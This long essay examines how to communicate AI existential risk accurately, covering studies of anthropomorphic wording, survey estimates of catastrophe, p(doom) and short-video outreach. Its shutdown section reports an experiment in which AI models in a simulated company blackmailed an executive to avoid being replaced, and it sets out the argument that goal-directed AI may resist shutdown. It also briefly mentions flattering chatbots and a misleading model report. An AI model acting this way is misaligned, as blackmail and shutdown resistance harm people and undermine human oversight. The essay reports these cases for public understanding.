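Critics of AI coverage often object to anthropomorphic language, which describes software in human terms. They worry that people who read that a model "thinks" or "wants" will overestimate what it can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes people's views.

Of 900 Americans recruited online between January and May 2026, the 815 who passed a reading test were kept in the study. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. In four of the five groups, the packets were seven or eight pages of neutral explanation of either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plainer wording. The human-like packet on language models mentions that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions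 they do", while the plainer one mentions that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". After exclusions, these groups had between 162 and 191 people each.

The researchers compared the groups on 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is little or no effect. With both technologies combined, the researchers found such evidence on 12 of the 13 measures, and the result for the other was inconclusive.

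For language models alone, only seven measures favoured it. The question about loss of control was among those with inconclusive results, so the study is less reassuring for explaining AI existential risk than its overall result suggests.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms from AI. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that safety testing works. The Bayes factors for these changes were about 147,000 and 37, which are both very strong evidence. The researchers conclude that what a text says probably matters more than whether its wording is human-like.

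That conclusion is plausible, but the danger text had no control group of its own. The researchers also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions themselves could account for some of that change. Even this text had no clear effect on views about loss of control.

Hou and colleagues don't claim that human-like wording has no effect. A single reading session can't show what happens to people who see such wording every day for years, and an effect too small for the study to detect could matter if it reached millions of people. They recommend studying repeated exposure.

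The neutral packets also didn't accuse any model of lying, and "it lied" is a more specific claim than "it makes decisions". Lying means saying something false with the intent to deceive. A transcript can show that a model's report was false, but intent is harder to establish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that even "says" can encourage readers to imagine an intentional speaker, and recommends describing the particular capacities a system has demonstrated.

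Short scripts can mostly follow that advice. "The model lied about the change" can become "the model's report left out the change it had made", which is only a few words longer. "It wanted to survive" can become "it tried to prevent its replacement". A writer who keeps "want" can explain once that it doesn't require feelings, as the comparison with a chess program does. Writers don't need to avoid every human verb, though. "The model threatened to expose him" is better than "the system generated text that was consistent with a coercive strategy", which obscures what happened.

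### Naming a risk or explaining how it arises

Writers who are short of time often keep the alarming outcome and cut the explanation. An experiment on health chatbots gives some idea of what the explanation adds. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read either general or health-specific cards, each describing a risk and giving an example. About half of them also read cards explaining the mechanism, for instance that chatbots generate answers from probabilities and that the source of an answer can be hard to trace.

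Everyone then viewed the same five scripted health conversations. Trust in chatbots averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read risk cards and 3.13 among those who had read only the disclaimer. Health-specific cards lowered trust further. The mechanism cards seemed to lower it a little more, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the main test was not statistically significant (P = 0.071). Neither kind of card made people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot.

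Participants' comments help explain that last result. Many said they would be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some also misread the examples. One person took a card about privacy to mean that an AI could "pull a real person's medical records".

In exploratory analyses, people who did better on two questions about how AI works gained confidence from the risk information, while those who did worse lost more trust and gained no confidence. People may need some background knowledge before an explanation helps them, and a fifteen-second clip is too short to supply it.

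The study by Zhou and colleagues therefore gives little reason to expect that explaining a mechanism will persuade people more than a warning alone, but it measured trust and confidence, not whether people could explain the risk. The mechanism is also a larger part of the shutdown claim than of a health warning. Without the point that a system can't reach its goal once it is off, the claim is just "AI will resist shutdown", which listeners can only accept or reject on the speaker's authority.

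### Cutting the shutdown premise

The shutdown premise is a useful test of these ideas, because a full explanation combines an argument with the blackmail experiment. With the main objections and the later results for Anthropic's models, it takes well over a minute to read aloud. This shorter version has 149 words, about a minute of speech:

> Suppose an AI system is working towards a goal and people are about to switch it off. A shutdown would stop it from reaching the goal, so it has a reason to resist. It doesn't need feelings for that, just as a chess program doesn't need them to protect its queen. In 2025, researchers tested 16 AI models in a simulated company. The models had access to email, learned that an executive was about to replace them, and had no milder way to object. Every model tried to blackmail him at least some of the time. When nobody was threatening to replace them and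 their goals didn't clash with the company's, none did. The researchers hadn't seen this in real use, and a system that resists might fail to prevent the shutdown. Some experts think future AI will be a tool with no goals of its own, so it would have nothing to protect.

The shorter script leaves out Bostrom, Anthropic, the affair and the term "instrumental convergence", and a listener will hardly miss them. It also leaves out the possibility that developers could train a system to accept shutdown, so a listener could wrongly conclude that every system with a goal will resist. Adding "unless its developers have trained it not to" after "resist" would fix this in eight words. Cutting the eleven-word sentence about the chess program would make room, since the point that feelings aren't necessary is already in the script.

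The shortened claim also omits the later result for Anthropic's models, so a listener might think that every chatbot on sale today still behaves this way. Keeping "in 2025" instead of replacing it with "recently" partly prevents that misunderstanding.

Fifteen seconds is enough for about 40 words. A careless cut might read:

> Scientists told 16 AI models they were about to be shut down. Every one turned to blackmail. Any AI with a goal will fight to survive, and nobody knows how to stop it.

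The shortened version omits that the company was simulated, so a listener would probably think the models had blackmailed a real person. It also omits that the blackmail stopped when the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict over goals, so blackmail sounds like something they might do at any time. Changing "has a reason to resist" to "will fight" turns a conditional argument into a prediction.

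There isn't enough room for both the argument and the experiment with their conditions. A writer could keep the argument, in 39 words:

> If an AI system is working towards a goal, a shutdown would stop it from getting there. So it could have a reason to resist, even without feelings. Some experts think future AI won't have goals of its own.

This version leaves out the experiment, so a listener might wrongly conclude that nobody has tested the idea. It also leaves out that resistance might fail, so they could assume that a system with a reason to resist would succeed.

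Or the writer could keep the experiment, in 38 words:

> In a simulated company, 16 AI models learned that they were about to be replaced, and they had no milder way to object. All of them sometimes tried blackmail. None tried it when they faced no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals.

This script omits the general argument. A listener might attribute the blackmail to spite, and wouldn't learn why some researchers expect the same problem in systems with quite different goals. Even if the two scripts were published as a pair, many viewers would see only one, so each has to be accurate by itself.

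### What can go and what has to stay

Names can usually be cut first. Few listeners need to know who coined a term or which university took part. A model's name matters, though, when the claim is about that model alone, and a speaker whose evidence comes from an AI company should say so, even without naming the company. History can also be cut, including earlier versions of the experiment and the argument's origins in philosophy, but a date should stay if it stops people from taking an old result for a current one. Most details of method can be cut too, such as the software that counted the blackmail attempts, unless they change the meaning of the result. For example, the speaker should keep the fact that the researchers closed off milder options, because it is part of the setting.

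A shortened script has to keep the setting, the "if" and the comparison. The word "simulated" may be enough to convey the setting, and "if" takes almost no room. A writer who has no room for the comparison should probably leave out the experiment as well.

A quick way to check a cut is to read someone the short version and then the full one. If the full version only tells them something new, the cut is probably fine. If it corrects a false impression, such as that a made-up company was real, the missing detail has to go back in, even if that means losing the best line in the script.

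## Saying how likely it is

A viewer who has followed a careful explanation of the shutdown problem may still want to know how worried to be. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but human extinction has never happened, so any figure for it is a judgement. Experts' judgements span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks it is effectively zero. Quoting only one of them would mislead people about what experts think, but a single figure that summarises the views of thousands of experts can also mislead.

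### One survey, three headlines

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Nearly all answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. The basic version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other versions specified a cause or a time limit. The means and medians below are from the paper's 2024 preprint.

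| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the basic version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The first row supports at least three headlines. "Experts put it at 5%" uses the median, "experts put it at one in six" uses the mean, and "most experts think it unlikely" is also true, since 53% answered below 10%. Someone who saw all three on different sites could easily think there had been three surveys. A listener may also take "one in six" to mean that one expert in six expects extinction.

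A small made-up example shows how the median and mean can be so far apart. Suppose ten researchers give these answers:

> 0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 80%

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5%. The answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16%. Nobody said 16%, and seven of the ten gave a lower figure. The most worried researcher's answer makes up half of the total. If that person had said 40%, the mean would drop to 12% and the median would stay at 5%.

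The median fairly describes a middling respondent, while the mean suits someone who considers all ten equally credible and needs one probability to act on. But the mean barely changes with how confident the sceptics are. If the researcher who said 1% had said one in a million, the mean would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Journalists have mixed up the median and the mean. IT Brew (2024) called the 5% an "average estimate", which most readers would understand as the mean. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the question about control had a median of 10%. The opening also left out disempowerment.

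Even the researchers describe this result inconsistently. They write in one place that up to 51% of respondents gave a chance "greater than" 10%, and in another "at least" 10%. "At least" must be correct, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median for that question couldn't have been exactly 10%.

### How the question changes the answer

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked about control gave higher figures. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since different people answered each version. But Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often judge a specific story more probable than the broader event that includes it, and AI researchers may do the same.

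Another comparison points the other way. The survey also asked all respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. That category is broader than extinction, and the question assumes that the technology arrives, so one would expect a higher figure than 16.2%. People probably gave the bad outcome a lower percentage because they also had to assign percentages to good ones. The median was still 5%, so the difference must be mostly among people who gave high answers. In the same question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, which one would not guess from the extinction figures alone.

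This gives some support to the criticism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. The answers still have some value, since quite different wordings produced a median of 5%.

Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Superforecasters know less about AI, but it isn't clear whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting is more useful for predicting an unprecedented event.

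### The newest survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the basic question. A headline writer could report that experts' estimate had doubled in a year.

That would exaggerate the change. Across all three versions of the question, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a shift of a few percentage points in that share was enough to move the median from one popular answer to the next. Likewise, if both researchers who said 5% in the made-up example say 10% instead, the median doubles, while the mean rises from 16% to 17%.

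Only about 10% of the people invited responded. The researchers think that staff at the leading AI companies were underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they predate the Hugging Face breach. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. As in polls of the public, asking people for their main concern is different from asking how likely they think a risk is.

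Asking a chatbot for a second opinion won't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the basic question. The models have presumably learned from text that discusses these surveys, so their answers aren't an independent check on them.

### p(doom)

In mathematics, P(A) is the probability of an event A. "p(doom)" began as a half-joking use of this notation and now informally means a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

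People quote a probability partly because it is short, but it also commits the speaker to a specific estimate. When two researchers both call the risk "serious", one may mean 2% and the other 50%. In video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't a representative sample.

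A bare p(doom) leaves out most of the forecast, including the time span. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) accurately reports Evan Hubinger's ten-year forecast of more than 10%, but the bullet points at the top of the article change the period to "this decade", which leaves only three or four years. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes the number, the ten years and the attribution to one Anthropic researcher in its headline. The time span matters because a 10% risk per decade that stayed constant for a century would add up to about 65%, whereas a 10% risk over the whole century is only about 1% per decade.

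Coverage can also leave out the outcome that a probability refers to. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic harm", such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if development continued as usual. A bad enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anybody, so this 10% measures something very different from Hubinger's.

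A p(doom) also combines the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence with the chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose one researcher puts these chances at 20% and 50% this century, and another puts them at 100% and 10%. Both have a p(doom) of 10%, but they would probably disagree about whether to ban the technology. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasts may already assume that governments will restrict AI. Anyone who used those forecasts to argue against restrictions would be arguing against the reason for the optimism.

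The last objection is that a percentage looks like a measurement. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* says the numbers in the Coxon affair "sounded precise" although the accounts of how extinction would happen were sparse. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the reporter that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If a weather forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them, but nobody can check a probability of extinction that way. The Forecasting Research Institute does score experts on shorter-term predictions about AI, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* explains. A good record on those predictions is some reason to listen to a person, though predicting next year's AI systems is very different from predicting the end of humanity.

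These objections apply mostly to a number given on its own. A speaker can also say who made the forecast and when, what outcome it refers to, what condition it assumes, and that the number is a judgement.

### Would words be safer?

Describing a risk in words avoids false precision but leaves listeners to supply their own numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Listeners could take that to mean 1% or 30%. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, described the same difficulty in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds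 they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how samples of people in 24 countries understood the phrases that the UN's climate panel uses, such as "very unlikely" for a chance below 10%. People read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning. If the same happens with AI, an audience that hears "very unlikely" may imagine a considerably larger risk than the speaker does.

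The choice of words also pushes people towards a conclusion. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) asked people whether a friend should try a medical treatment. Most recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when it was "quite uncertain" that it would, even though people gave the two phrases similar numerical values. "There is some chance that AI will kill everyone" and "it is doubtful that AI will kill everyone" could both describe an estimate of 10%, but they invite opposite reactions.

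Surveys that ask for answers in words rather than probabilities have the same weakness. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 30.4% thought it "very plausible" that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. A person can find something plausible and give it a probability of 5%, so these results can't be compared with those of AI Impacts.

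### Ranges and trust

Speakers sometimes hide uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make audiences trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people, including a preregistered replication with a national sample and a trial on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw the figure alone, and others saw it with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

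Those figures described things that statisticians can measure, such as how many people had moved to a country. A forecast of extinction is a harder case. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) covers a closer case, predictions of sea-level rise. Americans who read a prediction with a best and worst case trusted the scientists more than those who read only the prediction. The advantage disappeared when the text added that nobody could predict the full damage because storm surges are unpredictable.

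An honest statement about AI risk has to include something like that last admission, so a speaker shouldn't count on a range to win people over. Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, reports that the answer to whether AI will kill us all is "nobody knows", then "probably not", though the odds are still worryingly high. Saying "nobody knows" might lose some trust, but leaving it out would make "probably not" sound better founded than it is.

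### Showing that experts disagree

A range can mean that every expert is unsure, or that some are confident of a low figure and others of a high one. Audiences seem to react differently to the two cases. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none in the experiments it covered, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones. The spread is still a large part of any account of what experts think, though these findings might tempt a campaigner to quote only the median.

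Journalists often show disagreement by interviewing one expert from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave people the number of experts who agreed and disagreed with various claims. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling claims that most experts accepted from claims that divided them, even though they had also seen the counts.

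A debate between Yampolskiy and LeCun could mislead viewers in a similar way, by suggesting that experts are either certain of doom or certain of safety. Most answers in the AI Impacts surveys fall between those extremes. It would also help to explain why the two disagree. For instance, LeCun expects future AI to be a tool people can switch off, and Yampolskiy doesn't. Viewers can assess that reason more easily than bare estimates of 99% and zero.

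### Three wordings of one estimate

The 2024 survey result could appear in a script like this:

> Experts say there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

A listener could reasonably but wrongly infer that experts agree, that somebody calculated the figure, and that it refers to extinction alone. The sentence also gives no date, so a person who has just heard about Coxon's resignation may assume it means the next few years.

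> Most AI researchers think AI probably won't wipe out humanity.

This is accurate, since only 26% of respondents put the chance of even the broader outcome at 25% or more. But people would say the same about a risk of one in a million, so a listener could conclude that researchers see nothing to worry about.

In a survey from late 2024, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Half said 10% or more, including about a quarter who said 25% or more. About another quarter said 1% or less. These estimates are judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

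A listener can tell from this version that researchers disagree widely, that the outcome includes more than extinction, and that nobody measured the number. It takes about 20 seconds to read aloud. The basic question had no deadline, so people can still imagine their own, but adding "with no time limit" would fix that. They may also assume that the respondents represent all AI researchers, although nine in ten of those invited didn't reply.

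If there is room for only one figure, "half of the AI researchers in one survey said 10% or more" is better than "experts say 10%", because listeners can tell that the other half said less.

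## Fitting the claim to short video

Videos in a short-video feed start playing before the viewer has chosen them, whereas people on a news site see a headline and decide whether to open the story. The viewer only decides whether to leave, so someone who has cut a technical claim to 40 accurate words still has to keep people watching until the end of it.

### What the feed does to an argument

In 2020 TikTok published a description of how its main feed picks videos. Strong signs of interest, such as watching a longer video to the end, count for more than weak ones, such as living in the same country as the video's creator. An account's number of followers isn't a direct factor. The system may have changed since then, but *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) found something similar in records of 9.2 million views donated by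 347 TikTok users. Typically, about 10% of the videos that TikTok recommended to them came from accounts they followed.

A creator therefore can't choose an audience the way a magazine editor can. A video about why an AI system might resist shutdown may appear between a recipe and a football clip, in the feed of someone who has never heard of the creator. If many of the first viewers stop watching early, the feed is less likely to show it to anyone else.

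The opening seconds of a short video are important, but what holds viewers there may not hold them later. *An analytical and experimental study of the energy transition discourse on YouTube* compared a conversational channel with an academic one. In the full-length videos, the conversational channel kept more viewers near the start, while the academic one kept more through the middle. Only 15% of the audience watched the full-length videos to the end, compared with almost 75% for the brief versions.

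The TikTok users who donated their data left 55% of videos before the end. If a clip about AI did no better, more than half of its viewers would miss a condition stated in its last sentence.

Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, worked out his opening line by talking to strangers in bars and airports. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he told creators in Berkeley that terms like "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people, but that "I think we might all die" makes them ask for more. The sentence is short enough for a video, and "I think" and "might" keep it honest. But a stranger in a bar can ask why, and Ladish can hear when they have misunderstood him, whereas a creator has to guess the viewer's questions and answer them before the viewer leaves.

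Each clip also has to make sense on its own, because few recommendations come from accounts people follow. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes a video with more than 300,000 views in which a humanoid robot "shoots" a person. It was a role-play with a fake gun, but many commenters treated it as evidence that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can understand or control it. Anyone who saw only the shot could easily think a robot had tried to kill somebody.

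Links don't help much with this. YouTube made links in the descriptions and comments of Shorts unclickable in August 2023. On TikTok, creators often put a link on their profile page, which few viewers visit. Michaël Trazzi, who began posting daily clips about AI in 2025, reported on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, that about 0.5% of his viewers clicked on his profile. Those visits, about 5,000 in total, led to 4,000 plays of the three videos he had pinned there. A correction in a pinned video would therefore have had roughly four plays for every thousand views of his clips.

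Viewers can search for more information, but they may not find much without leaving the app. *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention* (2024) found that TikTok's search results sometimes stopped being relevant after five or six videos, while YouTube's were still relevant after 25. Commenters might also supply a condition missing from the video. Song and Chaudhry (2025), in *Fast Content, Shallow Engagement?*, found that comments under Shorts were briefer, more emotional and more fragmented than those under long videos, although this may be because people who like careful discussion prefer long videos.

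Makers of short videos also leave more out, at least on health. *Quality, reliability, and content completeness of Chinese-language short videos* compared 103 TikTok videos about impacted wisdom teeth with 96 on Bilibili, a Chinese site for longer videos. The median TikTok video lasted 53 seconds, scored 3 for completeness and had 357 shares. The median Bilibili video lasted just over five minutes, scored 4 and had about 26 shares. In *Tetanus Health Information on YouTube and TikTok*, the TikTok videos were again shorter and worse, but they didn't get significantly more likes or comments. Shorter videos aren't always more popular, so a creator who has a good longer version needn't assume that nobody will watch it.

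### Do people learn less from short videos?

Short video differs from a lecture or an article in several ways. The clips are brief, appear among unrelated clips, and use speech and moving pictures instead of text. Most experiments test only one of these differences, which may be why their results seem to conflict.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from studies that break material up. *Neuroscientists shed light on the illusion of learning from short videos* (Petrova, 2026) describes three studies by Meiting Wei, Guang-Heng Dong and colleagues. One group of students watched a continuous ten-minute section of a travel documentary. Another watched five to seven clips with the same spoken information, separated by filler such as silent drone footage. In the first study, 180 students thought they were just taking a break, and those who watched the clips did worse on a surprise quiz. In the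 second, 185 students knew a test was coming. The clip group again scored lower, and by the next day had forgotten a larger share of what it had learned.

The researchers also scanned the brains of 59 viewers. Activity in areas associated with attention and memory rose and fell together across people watching the continuous version, but much less so across people watching the clips. This fits the idea that the clip viewers were reorienting themselves, though the memory tests are more useful to a video maker. *Brain scans shed light on how short videos impair memory* (Petrova, 2026) reports another experiment in which people remembered less from fragmented clips than from one continuous video.

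Petrova doesn't report any measure of how much Wei's students thought they had learned, despite the headline about an "illusion of learning". The participants also couldn't swipe, and swiping itself may do some harm. In the second of two studies in *Swiping more, thinking less*, moving through the feed, rather than the content of the videos, made people less inclined to think analytically. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* found that 40 minutes of short video made students worse at remembering to do things they had planned.

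*Should educators be concerned?* (2025) found mixed effects on learning. According to Digitec, a Swiss retailer's magazine, students who learned from short videos remembered less than students who read a text. Watching entertainment clips beforehand didn't measurably reduce how much people learned, but it seemed to encourage superficial thinking. Thorsten Otto, one of the researchers, says short videos can still be suitable for teaching if they slow down and give viewers something to do.

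Keeping a video short seems fairly harmless in itself. *Leveraging Translational Science to Disseminate Evidence on Using Herbs and Spices* compared nutrition videos of about one and five minutes, and viewers of either length gained knowledge and confidence. In *The impact of short videos on student performance*, engineering students who had short course videos scored 9.0% higher on average in the final exam than those who had long ones (P = 0.03).

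Video also doesn't seem to be generally worse than other ways of teaching, though the evidence is mixed. *Instructional video versus text in undergraduate learning* cites a meta-analysis of studies in higher education, in which replacing other teaching methods with video led to small gains in learning. Studies that compared a narrated video with a transcript of its narration had less consistent results. In *Improved Learning Gain in Medical Students by Using Animated Whiteboard-Videos*, students got 80% of answers right after a surgery video and 73% after a textbook, with about equal scores beforehand.

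These students had a reason to pay attention, and a teacher had chosen what they watched. A person scrolling on a bus has neither advantage, so they are more like Wei's clip group. But Wei's videos were about travel, and none of these experiments tested a conditional argument like the shutdown premise. Forgetting part of that sort of claim may be worse than forgetting part of a documentary, because it can leave viewers believing something false instead of just knowing less. For example, they might remember the blackmail but forget that the company was simulated.

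There is little evidence here on overconfidence. The nutrition videos raised confidence and knowledge together, as good teaching should. The experiment comparing plain and academic video scripts doesn't help either, because all its videos were about two minutes long.

### Trazzi's clips

Trazzi had directed a documentary about the California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Gavin Newsom vetoed. In July 2025 he began posting one to three interview excerpts a day on TikTok and YouTube. He spent five or six hours a day listening to podcasts for good passages and another two or three editing. The clips got 1.3 million views in the first four weeks, 2.6 million in the next two weeks and 2.4 million in the two weeks after that.

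Nearly half of the 2.6 million came from one clip, in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, talked about AI agents and recursive self-improvement. Trazzi accepts that most of the value comes from a few clips that take off. On his funding page he sorted some successful ones by how directly they concerned AI safety:

| Trazzi's category | Clip | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Fully about AI safety | Technology critic Tristan Harris on the blackmail experiment | 176,000 |
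| Fully about AI safety | Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo on very fast AI progress | 55,000 |
| Partly about AI safety | OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever on AI doing all human jobs | 156,000 |
| Partly about AI safety | OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman on chatbots that flatter users | 400,000 |
| "AI is a big deal" | Altman on whether ChatGPT conversations stay private in a lawsuit | 600,000 |

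Five hand-picked clips can't establish a pattern, but most people who saw the privacy clip presumably learned nothing from it about losing control of AI. Under Trazzi's plan, which he calls "progressive exposure", viewers who like one video will see more of his, and some will move on to the ones about safety. He argues that most people who end up working on AI safety needed to hear about it several times from different sources. He avoids ending clips by asking viewers to sign or join something, because people then leave instead of watching again, and TikTok shows the clip to fewer people.

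Using interviews also limits what Trazzi can explain, because an interviewee may have stated the condition ten minutes earlier or not at all. Austin Chen, who donated to the project, asked how much someone can shape a message by choosing clips instead of making them. Trazzi replied that he would need original videos to convey exactly the message he wanted, but that many good interviews never reach young people because nobody has edited them for TikTok.

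### Two programmes for creators

The Frame Fellowship trains people to make their own material, including longer videos. Its first round ran in San Francisco for eight weeks between January and March 2026, and at least 60% of each fellow's output had to concern AI's effects on society. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by one of the founders, reports that the 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated total of over 7 million views. The average was about 27,000 views each, though a few hits could account for most of the total. The founder's main advice is to make more videos, test more ideas and get feedback sooner.

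The second round has 14 fellows and runs from 7 September to 15 November 2026. According to *Meet the Fellows*, some work directly with safety organisations, for instance turning Center for AI Safety research into popular videos. These fellows should find it easier to check a script with someone who knows the research, which a creator working alone from a press release can't do.

Plz Don't Kill Us was much looser. Nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, spent July 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley. They lived there rent-free and, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow*, got a $2,000 stipend. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that each fellow had to post a short video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm every day or leave. The videos could be on any subject, as long as they weren't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel.

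Ronny Fernandez, who ran the programme with the writer Aella, explains what he means by negligence in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* (2026). A creator is negligent if they could easily have found and understood the correct information but didn't. Fernandez would explain the mistake and publicly disown the creator if it kept happening. He considers deliberate deception unacceptable and would judge honest disagreements about complicated matters case by case. By his definition, the creator who called the blackmail prompts "totally neutral" was probably negligent, since the prompts were available to read.

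Although the organisers think AI might kill everyone, they tried hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to mention AI. They told Transformer they thought creators would make more authentic videos if they could be themselves. "It's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp," said Fernandez, who didn't want fellows to pretend to be worried in order to impress their mentors. The organisers also hoped that some fellows would build large, trusting audiences and be willing to help later. Tyler Alterman, one of the fellows, said that a pop star who suddenly began posting about AI safety would alienate many of her fans.

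The results were mixed. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers for videos about hair, make-up and fashion, posted about the Hugging Face breach. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, got more than 6 million views for a TikTok that corrected misinformation about how much water data centres use. Transformer gives no view count for his follow-up video, which added nuance. The most viewed video on the programme's feed was a sketch about a friend who texts her ex-boyfriend. Most fellows had no hit, and the organisers hadn't fully reviewed the results when Transformer's article came out.

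Fellows could choose their own subjects, but their videos showed little variety of opinion about the risk. Fernandez said he would encourage a fellow who wanted to argue against taking it seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that made that argument.

### Reach against influence

The case for this work is that some people will hear about AI risk in a feed or not at all. The Reuters Institute's figure of 12% who get news only from social and video networks supports this, as does Warren's audience, which is unlikely to overlap much with the readership of a safety forum. Fernandez argues that if companies are gambling with everybody's lives, it is better for more people to know.

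Some people who make longer videos about AI reply that short-video creators have little influence over their viewers and struggle to get them to buy a product or join an online group, let alone a protest. By one YouTuber's rough estimate, advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than of a long one. The data from TikTok users suggest a reason, since someone who mostly watches accounts they don't follow has little chance to come to trust any of them.

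Part of this dispute is about what the videos are for. A campaign that needs people to write to a politician should worry about the advertisers' prices. But someone who only wants to explain the shutdown premise has succeeded if a viewer understands it and then does nothing. A video's low influence over what people buy or join is weak evidence that they haven't understood it.

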